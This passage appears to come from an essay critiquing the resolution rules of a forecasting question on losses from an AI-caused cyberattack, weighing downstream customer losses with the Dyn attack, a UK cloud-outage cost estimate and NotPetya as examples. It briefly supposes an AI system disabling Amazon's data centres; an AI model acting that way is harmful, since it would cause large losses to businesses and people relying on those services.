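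Excluding downstream loss makes the question less relevant to what most people want to know. An attack like the one on Dyn would not count, however much Dyn's customers lost, because the attackers never entered the customers' computers. A more serious example is the Cyber Monitoring Centre's cloud study, which found that a 24-hour failure of Amazon's Dublin data centres would cost British organisations about £1 billion in direct revenue, not counting losses further along their supply chains, according to CIR Magazine's *Cloud outage could cost UK firms £1bn, report warns*. If an AI system caused that failure by disabling Amazon's machines, the rewritten question would count Amazon's loss and, at most, the losses of customers whose own systems the AI had reached.

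A writer could change rule 2 to include all customers. But few customers would publish their losses, so rule 6 would rarely settle the answer. The question would then depend on the kind of model that put NotPetya's cost anywhere between $3 billion and $57 billion.
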